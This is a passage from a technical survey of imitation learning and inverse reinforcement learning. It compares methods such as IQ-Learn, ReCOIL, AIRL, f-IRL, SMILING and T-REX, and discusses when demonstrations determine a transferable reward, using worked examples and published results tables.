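Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, begin with the game between a reward and a policy that Ho and Ermon analysed, and replace the reward with a soft Q-function, which counts future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. Given any Q, the best policy has a formula:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

The reward that Q implies also has one: r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]. One function therefore determines both players, and the game becomes a single maximisation:

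max_Q {E_{ρ_E}[φ(r(s,a))] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]}

The concave function φ determines which divergence is minimised. Garg and colleagues mostly use φ(r) = r − r²/4, which gives the χ²-divergence, the average of (ρ_π/ρ_E − 1)² under the demonstrator's marginal. If φ never decreases, the objective is concave in Q, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. The χ² version of φ is non-decreasing only while the implied rewards stay below 2.

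If Q starts at zero everywhere in the two-state world, the learner initially leaves A half of the time, and the objective is −0.1 log 2, or about −0.069. Lowering Q for staying raises the objective towards its maximum of zero. Nothing in the objective counteracts this change, so the learner comes to leave A every time.

The starting value is also minus the cloning loss for this learner, and the reason is general. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and the flow constraints let us rewrite the V(s₀) term as an average over the demonstrator's marginal, the χ² objective equals

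E_{ρ_E}[log π(a|s)] − ¼ E_{ρ_E}[r(s,a)²]

This is behavioural cloning with a penalty on the size of the implied reward. Garg and colleagues use the formula when the learner can't interact with the environment, and they note that it resembles regularised cloning. The penalty links Q at each step to V at the next, and the environment's dynamics enter through this link. When they removed the link by setting γ to 0 on a pole-balancing task, training became unstable and returns decayed.

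If the learner can interact with the environment, IQ-Learn estimates the V term partly from the learner's own transitions, which cover states that the demonstrations miss. In a toy task of 100 steps whose only demonstration skipped one state, cloning scored 54 out of 100 and IQ-Learn scored 100, because it could learn which action led back to the demonstrated states.

With continuous actions, the sum in V has no simple formula, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network after all. Garg and colleagues still call this non-adversarial, since the policy moves directly towards exp Q instead of following the gradient of a shared objective. These are their average returns from a single demonstration:

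| Task | GAIL | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

### What does each method assume about its data?

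Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual RL*, derive IQ-Learn and many other methods from one optimisation problem. It asks for the marginal ρ that earns the most reward while staying close to a reference marginal ρ_O:

max_ρ {E_ρ[r(s,a)] − α D_f(ρ || ρ_O)}, subject to the Bellman flow constraints

Setting r to zero and ρ_O to ρ_E turns this into imitation. The constraints are linear, and their Lagrange multipliers are value functions. If we write the constraints for a particular policy, there is one multiplier Q(s,a) for each state-action pair, and the policy remains as a second player. IQ-Learn takes this form, and ValueDICE has the same structure with ν = −Q and an extra logarithm. If we write only one constraint per state, the multipliers are V(s) and the policy drops out, leaving a single minimisation over V.

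These objectives average over the demonstrator's marginal, so they offer no obvious place for other recordings, such as clumsy attempts at the same task. Some methods make room for a second dataset, with marginal ρ_S, by splitting the log ratio:

log(ρ_π/ρ_E) = log(ρ_π/ρ_S) + log(ρ_S/ρ_E)

One of them, SMODICE, trains a discriminator once to estimate the last term and then solves the minimisation over V. The split works only if the second dataset covers everything the demonstrator does, because otherwise ρ_S/ρ_E is zero somewhere and its logarithm is infinite.

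Sikchi and colleagues' own method, ReCOIL, avoids both the discriminator and this coverage assumption. It mixes the second dataset into both distributions, matching βρ_π + (1 − β)ρ_S to βρ_E + (1 − β)ρ_S, much as ValueDICE does with its replay data. The mixtures agree exactly when ρ_π = ρ_E, whatever the second dataset contains. But if neither dataset shows how to get back to the demonstrator's path, ReCOIL can't learn to do so offline.

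They gave each method one expert trajectory plus a large unlabelled dataset with some expert runs hidden in it. The table shows normalised returns for four cases:

| Task and second dataset | SMODICE | Cloning the full dataset | ReCOIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random behaviour and 200 expert runs | 80.2 | 2.3 | 80.2 | 88.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random behaviour and 30 expert runs | 2.3 | 2.2 | 76.9 | 88.8 |
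| Walker2d, random behaviour and 30 expert runs | 107.2 | 0.7 | 83.2 | 106.9 |
| Hammering, human and expert runs | −0.1 | 122.6 | 125.2 | 125.7 |

SMODICE should collapse when coverage is thin, as it did on HalfCheetah, but it did better than ReCOIL on Walker2d, where coverage was equally thin. On the hammering task, plain behavioural cloning nearly matched the demonstrator, so most of the data was probably good enough to copy.

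### Comparing averages instead of ratios

All of these methods use f-divergences, which depend on density ratios. Integral probability metrics (IPMs) compare averages instead. An IPM takes a class of test functions and finds the one whose average differs most between the two marginals:

sup_h {E_{ρ_E}[h(s,a)] − E_{ρ_π}[h(s,a)]}

If the class contains the true reward, the IPM divided by 1 − γ bounds how much return the learner can lose relative to the expert. The class of functions with values between −½ and ½ gives total variation, which is therefore both an IPM and an f-divergence. Functions whose slope never exceeds 1 give the Wasserstein distance, and weighted sums of a few features give Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning.

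To see why the class matters, suppose the demonstrator always stands at position 0 on a line and the learner always stands at position d:

| d | KL, either direction | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | infinite | 0.693 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing d from 1 to 0.1 is clearly progress, but only the Wasserstein distance reflects it. The f-divergences have no useful gradient until the two positions coincide. A total variation test function can be ½ at 0, −½ at d and anything in between, so it needn't show which way the learner should move. A Wasserstein test function must fall steadily from 0 to d, so using it as a reward gives the learner more for every small step towards 0.

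Practical discriminators suffer less from this problem than the example suggests. Many adversarial methods use gradient penalties that limit the discriminator's slope, which gives it some of the Wasserstein distance's behaviour. Using the Wasserstein distance doesn't remove the game, because some procedure still has to search for h. Garg and colleagues tried this distance in IQ-Learn and found it harder to stabilise than χ² on complex tasks.

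### Three kinds of moments

A moment here is the average of a test function. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, classify imitation methods by the moments they match. Let ε be the largest mismatch per step, with test functions scaled to a fixed range, and H the number of steps in a run:

| Moments | Where the method compares behaviour | Needs | Worst-case loss | Examples |
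|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Along complete runs of both policies | The environment | εH | GAIL |
| Off-policy Q | In the demonstrator's states | Demonstrations only | εH² | Cloning, ValueDICE |
| On-policy Q | In the learner's states | The environment, and a demonstrator who answers queries | εkH | DAgger |

Reward moments compare how much each policy would earn under a candidate reward. Q moments compare how the two policies' actions at each state would affect everything that follows. The constant k is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

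The gap between εH and εH² comes from compounding errors. An off-policy method measures error only on the demonstrator's states, so when a learner steps off a cliff, it counts one wrong action. A reward-matching method also counts every step the learner then spends at the bottom, so the same ε allows far fewer falls.

ValueDICE thus needs no learner samples, but it has the same worst case as cloning. Foster and colleagues' later bound for cloning with log loss is better than this worst case, under the conditions already described. The drawback of reward matching is that a small ε is harder to reach. Swamy and colleagues consider a tree in which every sequence of actions leads somewhere different. With two actions and 20 steps, a reward-matching learner chooses among about a million trajectories, whereas a Q-matching learner makes 20 separate choices between two actions. They also prove that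 when mistakes are unrecoverable, a fixed rate of wrong actions can cause a quadratic loss even if the demonstrator answers queries.

### When the opponent has a formula

For some classes of test function, we can write down the best one without training anything. Swamy and colleagues use this in AdRIL, an algorithm whose reward is high near demonstrated state-action pairs and low near pairs from the learner's earlier runs. It did better than GAIL in all their test environments.

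Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, do the same for weighted sums of features. Let ψ_E and ψ_π be the discounted totals of the features along the demonstrator's and the learner's runs. Among weight vectors of a given length, the one that separates the two policies most points along ψ_E − ψ_π, so the reward is

r(s) = features(s) · (ψ_E − ψ_π)

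An ideal classifier has a formula too, u/(1 + u), but it contains unknown densities. This one contains only averages.

A successor-feature network predicts the future totals of the features from each state and action. Multiplying its output by the weight vector gives the learner's Q-function for this reward, so the algorithm needs no separate value network. The algorithm also learns the features during training, and the best ones came from a network that predicts the next state. Matching the expert's feature totals ensures a return close to the expert's only if the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, which is not guaranteed.

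Jain and colleagues tested successor feature matching on ten simulated control tasks, using a single demonstration that contained no actions. Its mean normalised return was 16% higher than that of its competitors, which included GAIfO, cloning and IQ-Learn, even though cloning and IQ-Learn had the demonstrator's actions. When the researchers switched to an older, weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, successor feature matching did almost as well as before, while the adversarial methods got worse. They wrote their own version of GAIfO because they knew of no official one, so their implementation could explain part of GAIfO's lower return.

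### Matching scores

Adding noise also makes the KL divergence finite in the example of the two positions. If we blur both with a bell curve of standard deviation σ, the divergence is d²/(2σ²) in either direction, which falls smoothly as the learner approaches. Diffusion models are trained on data blurred in this way, at many noise levels. They learn the score, the gradient of the log density, which points towards more probable states. In the example, the two scores differ by d/σ² everywhere.

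Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, build a method called SMILING on this difference. They minimise the squared gap between the learner's and the demonstrator's scores, averaged over noise levels and over the learner's states:

1. Train a score network on the demonstrator's states, once.
2. Train a second score network on the states that all earlier policies visited.
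3. Add noise to a state and have both networks predict the noise. The cost of the state is the first network's squared error minus the second's.
4. Train a policy to keep this cost low, then return to step 2.

A state receives a low penalty if the network trained on demonstrations has a lower error on it than the second network, which is trained on the learner's data. This has the same structure as Lee and colleagues' state marginal matching, with scores in place of densities. Wu and colleagues still write it as a zero-sum game between the policy and the second network, but the second network now solves an ordinary regression problem, for which refitting to all past data is a provably stable strategy.

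Their bound on the loss grows only linearly with the horizon, and it applies to a random mixture of all the policies rather than to the last one. If the demonstrator's return hardly varies between runs, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrated states, whereas typical bounds for IPM methods shrink as 1/√N. The proof assumes that the network class can represent the score of every policy and that step 4 comes close to the best policy each time.

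In experiments with five demonstrations that contained no actions, SMILING beat its competitors on five of six tasks, most of them with a simulated humanoid. On the sixth task, sitting down, no method reached the demonstrator's level, though SMILING learned fastest. The comparison with Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an adversarial method, is the most informative because Wu and colleagues gave both methods the same reinforcement learning algorithm and network size. On a running task, Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned faster at first but began to oscillate after two million steps, while SMILING kept improving and overtook it.

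These results favour the newer methods, but each comes from the paper that introduced the winning method. IQ-Learn nearly matched its demonstrators in Garg and colleagues' tests, but it did worse than successor feature matching in one later paper and worse than SMILING on most tasks in another. Neither later paper compares successor feature matching with SMILING.

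## Does matching behaviour recover the reward behind it?

Every method so far produces a policy. That is enough in the environment the demonstrations came from, where a learner with the right marginal earns nearly the demonstrator's return under any reward. This guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. If somebody moves the walls of a maze, the old actions may lead to a dead end, but an agent that knows where the goal is can plan a new route. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that economists face the same problem when they forecast how people will respond to a new economic policy. People's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a good forecast needs the rewards behind those rules.

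Adversarial methods train what is called a reward, but it can't teach a new policy the task once the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly. At that point the ideal classifier outputs ½ for every state-action pair, so GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) is log 2 everywhere and AIRL's reward log D − log(1 − D) is 0 everywhere. The rewards used to train the learner existed only during training, and each measured how the learner differed from the demonstrator at that moment.

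### Many rewards fit one policy

A state-action marginal determines the demonstrator's policy in the states it visits, but it can't be used to distinguish between the many rewards that lead to the same policy. If the demonstrator maximises only its return, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

Most work on the problem therefore assumes a demonstrator that maximises reward plus entropy. Such a demonstrator chooses better actions more often, so its probabilities carry information about how much better they are. Let V(s) be the discounted total of reward and entropy that it can expect from state s onwards. The policy formula from IQ-Learn, π = exp(Q − V), then rearranges to

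r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

Unlimited demonstrations would reveal π_E and the transition probabilities, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function V in this formula gives a reward for which π_E is optimal, and that there are no other such rewards. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The n missing numbers are the values of V.

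Any two rewards in this family differ by a shaping term, γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where Φ is the difference between their value functions.

A small example, adapted from one by Fu and colleagues, shows why this matters. An agent in a hall can take the left door to room A or the right door to room B. From either room, the only action is to go back to the hall. With γ = 0.9, here are three rewards:

| | Left door | Right door | In room A | In room B |
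|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward 3 | −0.34 | −1.24 | 0 | 0 |

Under all three rewards, going left is worth 0.9 more than going right, so the demonstrator goes left 71% of the time. Reward 3 is log π_E, the member of the family with V = 0. It describes a demonstrator with no reason to look ahead, and Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume this.

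Now suppose somebody swaps the two rooms. Under reward 1, the agent switches to the right door and still reaches room A 71% of the time. Under rewards 2 and 3, it keeps preferring the left door and ends up in room B 71% of the time.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment, as long as s' is the state the agent actually reaches. Reward 2 fails because it depends only on the state and action. Its 0.9 for "left door" is the discounted value of the room the door used to lead to, and it stays the same after the swap.

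### AIRL's answer

AIRL avoids the vanishing reward by giving its classifier a special form, D = exp g/(exp g + π). At a perfect match D is still ½, but g must then equal log π_E, so g can be kept as a reward. If g can be any function of state and action, however, it is reward 3, which Fu and colleagues describe as "heavily entangled" with the training environment.

Their remedy is to split g into two networks:

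g(s,s') = r̂(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The reward network r̂ receives only the current state, so it can't store where each action leads. The shaping network Φ is meant to absorb that information. After training, we keep r̂ and discard Φ.

To see why the split can work, suppose that the true reward depends only on the state and that transitions are deterministic. Take two actions in the same state s, one leading to s₁ and the other to s₂. In the formula for log π_E, the terms r(s) and V(s) are the same for both actions, so they cancel:

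log π_E(a₁|s) − log π_E(a₂|s) = γ[V(s₁) − V(s₂)]

The demonstrator's preferences therefore reveal the difference in value between any two states that it can reach in one step from a common state. Fu and colleagues call such states linked, and they extend the term to states connected by a chain of links. If all states are linked, the environment is "decomposable", and V and the reward are each determined up to a constant.

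The hall and its two rooms fail this condition. Rooms A and B are linked, and the 0.9 preference for the left door correctly shows that A is worth 1 more than B. But no state leads both to the hall and to a room, so nothing ties the hall's value to theirs. A reward of 1.8 in the hall, −1 in room A and −2 in room B depends only on the state, yet it leads to exactly the same behaviour as reward 1. Every visit to the hall earns an extra 1.8, and the room that follows costs an extra 2, which discounts to 1.8. In a new environment where the agent may also stay in the hall, the two rewards part. The agent stays on 40% of its steps there under reward 1 and on 91% under the other one. (If the option to stay had existed during training, all three states would have been linked, and this ambiguity would never have arisen.)

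Fu and colleagues prove three results about this design. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the environment is decomposable. Any state-only reward that reproduces the optimal policy there equals the true reward up to a constant, and so gives the right policy under all other dynamics. Conversely, Theorem 5.2 shows that a reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must be state-only. Theorem C.1 adds to the assumptions of Theorem 5.1 that transitions are deterministic and AIRL reaches its optimum. Then r̂ is the true reward and Φ is the value function, each up to a constant. In a random environment, the shaping term uses only the next state that occurred, whereas the formula for r needs the average over all possible next states.

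Two of these theorems need correcting. Theorem 5.2 as worded includes rewards that depend on s', which conflicts with the 1999 result on reward shaping. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) isn't state-only, yet it gives the right policy under all dynamics. The theorem holds for rewards that depend only on state and action, because in an environment where actions don't affect the next state, a state-only reward makes all actions equally good and a reward that varies with the action doesn't.

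Cao and colleagues found the other gap. The definition of decomposability in the AIRL paper leaves the role of actions unclear, and on some readings Theorem 5.1 is false. In an environment with a single action, after which any state can follow any other, all states are linked, but watching an agent that has no choices reveals nothing about its reward. More generally, when transitions are random, preferences between actions reveal only differences in the average value of the next state. Cao and colleagues restore the result by also requiring each state to have at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states.

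### Does AIRL's reward transfer?

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the reward was 1 for leaving one particular state and 0 otherwise. The state-only version recovered this reward. When they drew new transition probabilities and trained a new policy on the recovered reward, the policy was optimal. A policy trained on the reward from the state-action version was barely better than random.

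In one of the two continuous tasks that followed, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The opening in the wall moved from the left side to the right between training and testing. No method except state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The policy that GAIL had learned in the old maze scored −29.9, and rewards from GAN-GCL, the earlier method that classifies whole trajectories, led to scores of about −40. With state-action rewards, the agent took its old path, which was now blocked.

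In the other task, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and then Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of its legs. These are the average returns over five runs on the damaged robot:

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| GAIL, policy transferred | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

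With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its two remaining legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. This is good evidence that the reward captured something about the goal. But if AIRL had recovered the true reward up to a constant, retraining should have given a result close to 315.5, and it gave less than half that.

Restricting the reward to states also reduced performance in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version. Many real rewards, such as a penalty for energy use, depend on the action.

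Later papers often report that AIRL transfers poorly. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) collect these reports and defend the method. They attribute much of the poor transfer to SAC, which several of the critics had used inside AIRL. According to their analysis, SAC's entropy bonus adds a term to the recovered reward that depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the training environment.

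That term appears because their derivation gives the learner an entropy bonus and the demonstrator none. When both have the same bonus, as in Fu and colleagues' proof, it cancels. The risk is therefore real, but it comes from a mismatch between demonstrator and learner rather than from SAC itself. They advise recovering the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's data, and then using SAC to train the new policy in the changed environment. They report better transfer this way on mazes and on the ant, a result that doesn't depend on the proof.

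They also want to replace decomposability with a condition from linear algebra, which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) develops further. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, I the identity matrix, and |S| the number of states. The claim is that, when γ is close to 1, AIRL can recover a transferable reward if P − I has rank |S| − 1. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou then show that large random transition matrices almost always meet this condition, and conclude that the trouble lies in the reinforcement learning algorithm and not in AIRL.

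The hall and its rooms are a counterexample. There are three states and the rank is 2, so the environment passes the test, but we have just seen two state-only rewards that fit the same behaviour and lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The derivation fails because it averages over the demonstrator's actions. This removes the differences between actions, which were the only source of information about V. The fact that random matrices nearly always pass this test is therefore not evidence that the reward is recoverable.

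### A reward that stays put

f-IRL, from Ni and colleagues, takes a different route to a reusable reward. The quantity it trains is the reward r_θ(s) itself, a network with weights θ, and the policy is always (approximately) the one that is optimal for the current reward plus an entropy bonus. The loop is:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Estimate the density ratio u(s) between the demonstrator's states and the policy's.
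3. Change the reward so as to lower the divergence between the two state marginals, then return to step 1.

For step 3, we need to know how a higher reward in one state changes the time spent in all the others. Suppose the environment is deterministic with a fixed starting state. The optimal policy then produces each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(total reward/α), where α is the weight on entropy. If we raise the reward of a state slightly, trajectories through that state become more common, and so do all the other states along them. How much each state gains depends on how often the two occur together, which is why the gradient turns out to be a covariance over the policy's trajectories:

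∇D_f = 1/(αT) × cov(Σ_t h(u(s_t)), Σ_t ∇r_θ(s_t)), where h(u) = f(u) − u f'(u)

T is the number of steps in a run. The function h is the envelope reward with its sign reversed, so it is lowest in states the learner visits too rarely. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward along trajectories that pass through those states. When the distributions match, h is the same everywhere, so the covariance is zero and the reward stops changing, rather than fading to a constant as a discriminator's reward does.

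Ni and colleagues present this gradient as exact without restricting it to deterministic environments. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim, Shiragur and colleagues call the exponential formula for trajectories a common misconception when transitions are random. In their counterexample, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. The formula gives high-reward trajectories extra probability, but no policy can make them more likely. This probably matters little for the nearly deterministic robots in the f-IRL experiments.

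f-IRL matches only state marginals, which determine the policy under its assumptions, though not in general. Suppose two policies have the same state marginal, and each is optimal, with an entropy bonus, for some state-only reward. Either reward gives both policies the same return, so their entropies must be equal. Both are then optimal for the same reward, and since that optimum is unique, they are the same policy. Fu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 then applies, with the same conditions on the environment.

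To check whether the reward learned by f-IRL can be reused, Ni and colleagues learned it from a single demonstration and then trained new policies on it from scratch. These policies reached 93% of the demonstrator's return on Hopper, 88% on Walker2d, 102% on HalfCheetah and 82% on Ant. AIRL's reward gave −3% on HalfCheetah, the only task they tried it on. But maximum entropy IRL, a much older method that also trains a policy for each reward, did about as well as f-IRL, reaching between 79% and 96%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a reward that doesn't depend on the current policy, and little from the choice of divergence.

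On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and maximum entropy IRL 145.5. The table also lists 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward, but these figures come from Fu and colleagues, who used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The small lead over AIRL therefore means little, and all three methods score far below the true reward. The table's figure for GAIL, −29.9, is GAIL's score on the maze in the AIRL paper.

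A reusable reward can also speed up exploration. In a square room, Ni and colleagues learned a reward that rises with distance from the agent's starting corner and whose optimal policy spreads evenly over the floor. They then used it as the potential Φ in a shaping term added to a new task, which had a distant goal and distracting rewards closer by. SAC did poorly on this task without the shaping term but much better with it. By the 1999 theorem, the term can't change which policy is optimal. Rewards derived from the final discriminators of GAIL and f-MAX had a different shape that doesn't lead to even coverage.

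### What narrows the family?

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is one way to shrink the family, but we can't check this assumption using behaviour from a single environment if we never consider other rewards. The alternative is to collect better data, since more of the same doesn't help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that some ambiguity remains even with infinitely many demonstrations, and that the same is true of comparisons between trajectories, another popular data source. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Every reward in the family above works equally well for training a policy in the original environment.

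#### Other environments and other discount factors

The doors show how a second environment helps. This time, let the reward depend on the door as well as on the room. With the rooms in their original places, the demonstrator's preference for the left door tells us that

(left − right) + 0.9 × (A − B) = 0.9

where each name stands for the reward there. With the rooms swapped, the demonstrator prefers the right door by the same margin:

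(left − right) − 0.9 × (A − B) = −0.9

Adding the equations shows that the doors have equal rewards, and subtracting them shows that room A's reward is 1 higher than room B's. This rules out reward 2.

We could also have told the two rewards apart by watching a less patient demonstrator. With γ = 0.5 and the rooms in their original places, someone who wants to be in room A goes left only 62% of the time, because the room is one step away and the future now counts for less. Someone who likes the left door for its own sake still goes left 71% of the time.

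Cao and colleagues prove in general that if two demonstrators share a reward but differ enough in their discount factors or their environments, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. They differ enough when a certain system of linear equations in the two unknown value functions has no solutions except those in which one of the functions is constant. The system has one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state, so with a fair number of actions the condition is usually easy to meet. The hall example, with so few actions, doesn't meet it. Neither the swap nor the second discount factor helps identify the reward for being in the hall itself, because the agent spends every other step there regardless.

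The theorem assumes we know both policies exactly. If the two environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly identical, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

#### Runs with a known end

A demonstrator who knows when the run will end provides similar information without a second environment. Only immediate reward matters to it on the last step, but with ten steps left it can do better by first moving to a state that offers more reward later. Observing it at different distances from the end is therefore somewhat like observing demonstrators with different discount factors.

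Kim and colleagues study this case with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state. The demonstrator's behaviour then always determines the total reward of each possible trajectory, up to a constant. We can split these totals into rewards for individual state-action pairs only if the trajectories are varied enough. With no discounting, each total gives a linear equation in those rewards, with coefficients that count how often the trajectory visits each pair. These equations must have a unique solution. For the hall and its rooms they don't, because all trajectories of a given length visit the hall equally often.

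Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and to any known reward at the end of the run. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a run of d + 1 steps is long enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the reward doesn't change over time.

#### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Recent work has shifted from whether the reward can be recovered to how much data is needed to recover it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) derives finite-sample guarantees for one source environment and one known target. These guarantees require the source data to cover the situations that arise in the target.

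Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for a demonstration. A laboratory can often change the friction or the position of an object easily, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Their algorithm first goes through the available environments in turn. It then picks the environment whose optimal policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and requests the next demonstration there.

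They prove that after n rounds, the loss in the worst available environment is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many environments there are. In a new environment, additional error can come from parts of the reward that matter there but do not affect behaviour in any training environment. No number of further demonstrations removes this error.

In the experiments, each environment had 20 states and 5 actions. The learners were trained on 100 demonstrations in total and then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss relative to the demonstrator, multiplied by 100. The ten training environments differed from one another by about the same amount in one case and by uneven amounts in the other.

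| Method | Training environments | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, active choice | 10 | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, each in turn | 10 | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL | 1 | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL | 1 | 26.6 | 96.1 |

The last three rows are a warning. With demonstrations from a single environment, inferring a reward and planning with it did worse than copying the policy and using it unchanged. GAIL's leftover reward did worst of all. The advantage of IRL appeared only when the demonstrations came from several environments, and in the uneven case visiting them in turn was hardly better than cloning from one. (The active version in the table skips the initial tour. The proof needs that tour, but the algorithm did slightly better without it.)

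On 100 small mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 spread evenly. It often picked mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that none of the other squares has any reward.

These environments have at most 49 states, and retraining a policy for every environment after each demonstration would take a lot of resources for a robot. The method also assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and that the learner knows how much weight the demonstrator puts on entropy. If either assumption is wrong, Villin and colleagues' guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimum.

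## When does a perfect match still miss what the demonstrator wanted?

A perfect copy of the demonstrator's behaviour may not be what the demonstrator wanted, even in the environment where the demonstrations took place. If a cook accidentally burns the toast one morning in ten, a learner that matches the cook perfectly burns it just as often.

### Copied mistakes

A divergence penalises every departure from the demonstrator's behaviour, including improvements. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state world wants to be in B but leaves A with probability only 0.5 at each step. A learner that left immediately would do better but would no longer match the demonstrator, so minimising the divergence would train it to leave with probability 0.5 as well.

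Random slips are fairly easy to remove. If the demonstrator picks the right action in each state nine times out of ten, a learner that always takes the demonstrator's most common action will always be right. This doesn't work for systematic mistakes, because then the most common action is wrong.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use extra information, a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network r̂(s) so that better demonstrations get higher total rewards. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals that the network assigns to two demonstrations, it predicts that the second is better with probability

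exp R₂ / (exp R₁ + exp R₂)

and training makes these predictions agree with the ranking. Short clips from the demonstrations supply thousands of pairs to compare. Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximises r̂. The hope is that whatever separates poor play from mediocre play also separates mediocre play from good play.

Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. They ranked the demonstrations by true score but hid the score from the reward network. These are the average scores for five of the games:

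| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. We can learn little about the limits of matching from GAIL's scores on these games, because GAIL didn't come close to matching the demonstrations. The simulated robots are a better test. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, T-REX clearly outperformed its demonstrations at every level of quality, while GAIL usually did no better than the average demonstration.

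A high score doesn't prove that T-REX inferred the right goal. On Q*bert, its learned reward tracked the true score poorly, and the policy succeeded by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained. On Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear result.

The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. When paid workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, their judgements matched the true scores in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

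### Can behaviour alone reveal which actions were mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't infer a person's preferences from their behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

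Consider someone who takes the slowest route to work every morning. At least five explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To arrive early | Very badly |
| To arrive late | Well |
| Each turn for its own sake | Well, without looking ahead |
| Anything but the turns they take | Always the worst option |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

The last row works for any reward, because a planner that ignores the reward can produce any policy. The third row is another form of the reward log π_E from the hall example, which fits the behaviour but doesn't explain it.

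If a demonstrator is known to be rational, observing them in other environments helps narrow down their reward. It doesn't help here, because each of these strange explanations can reproduce the person's behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy.

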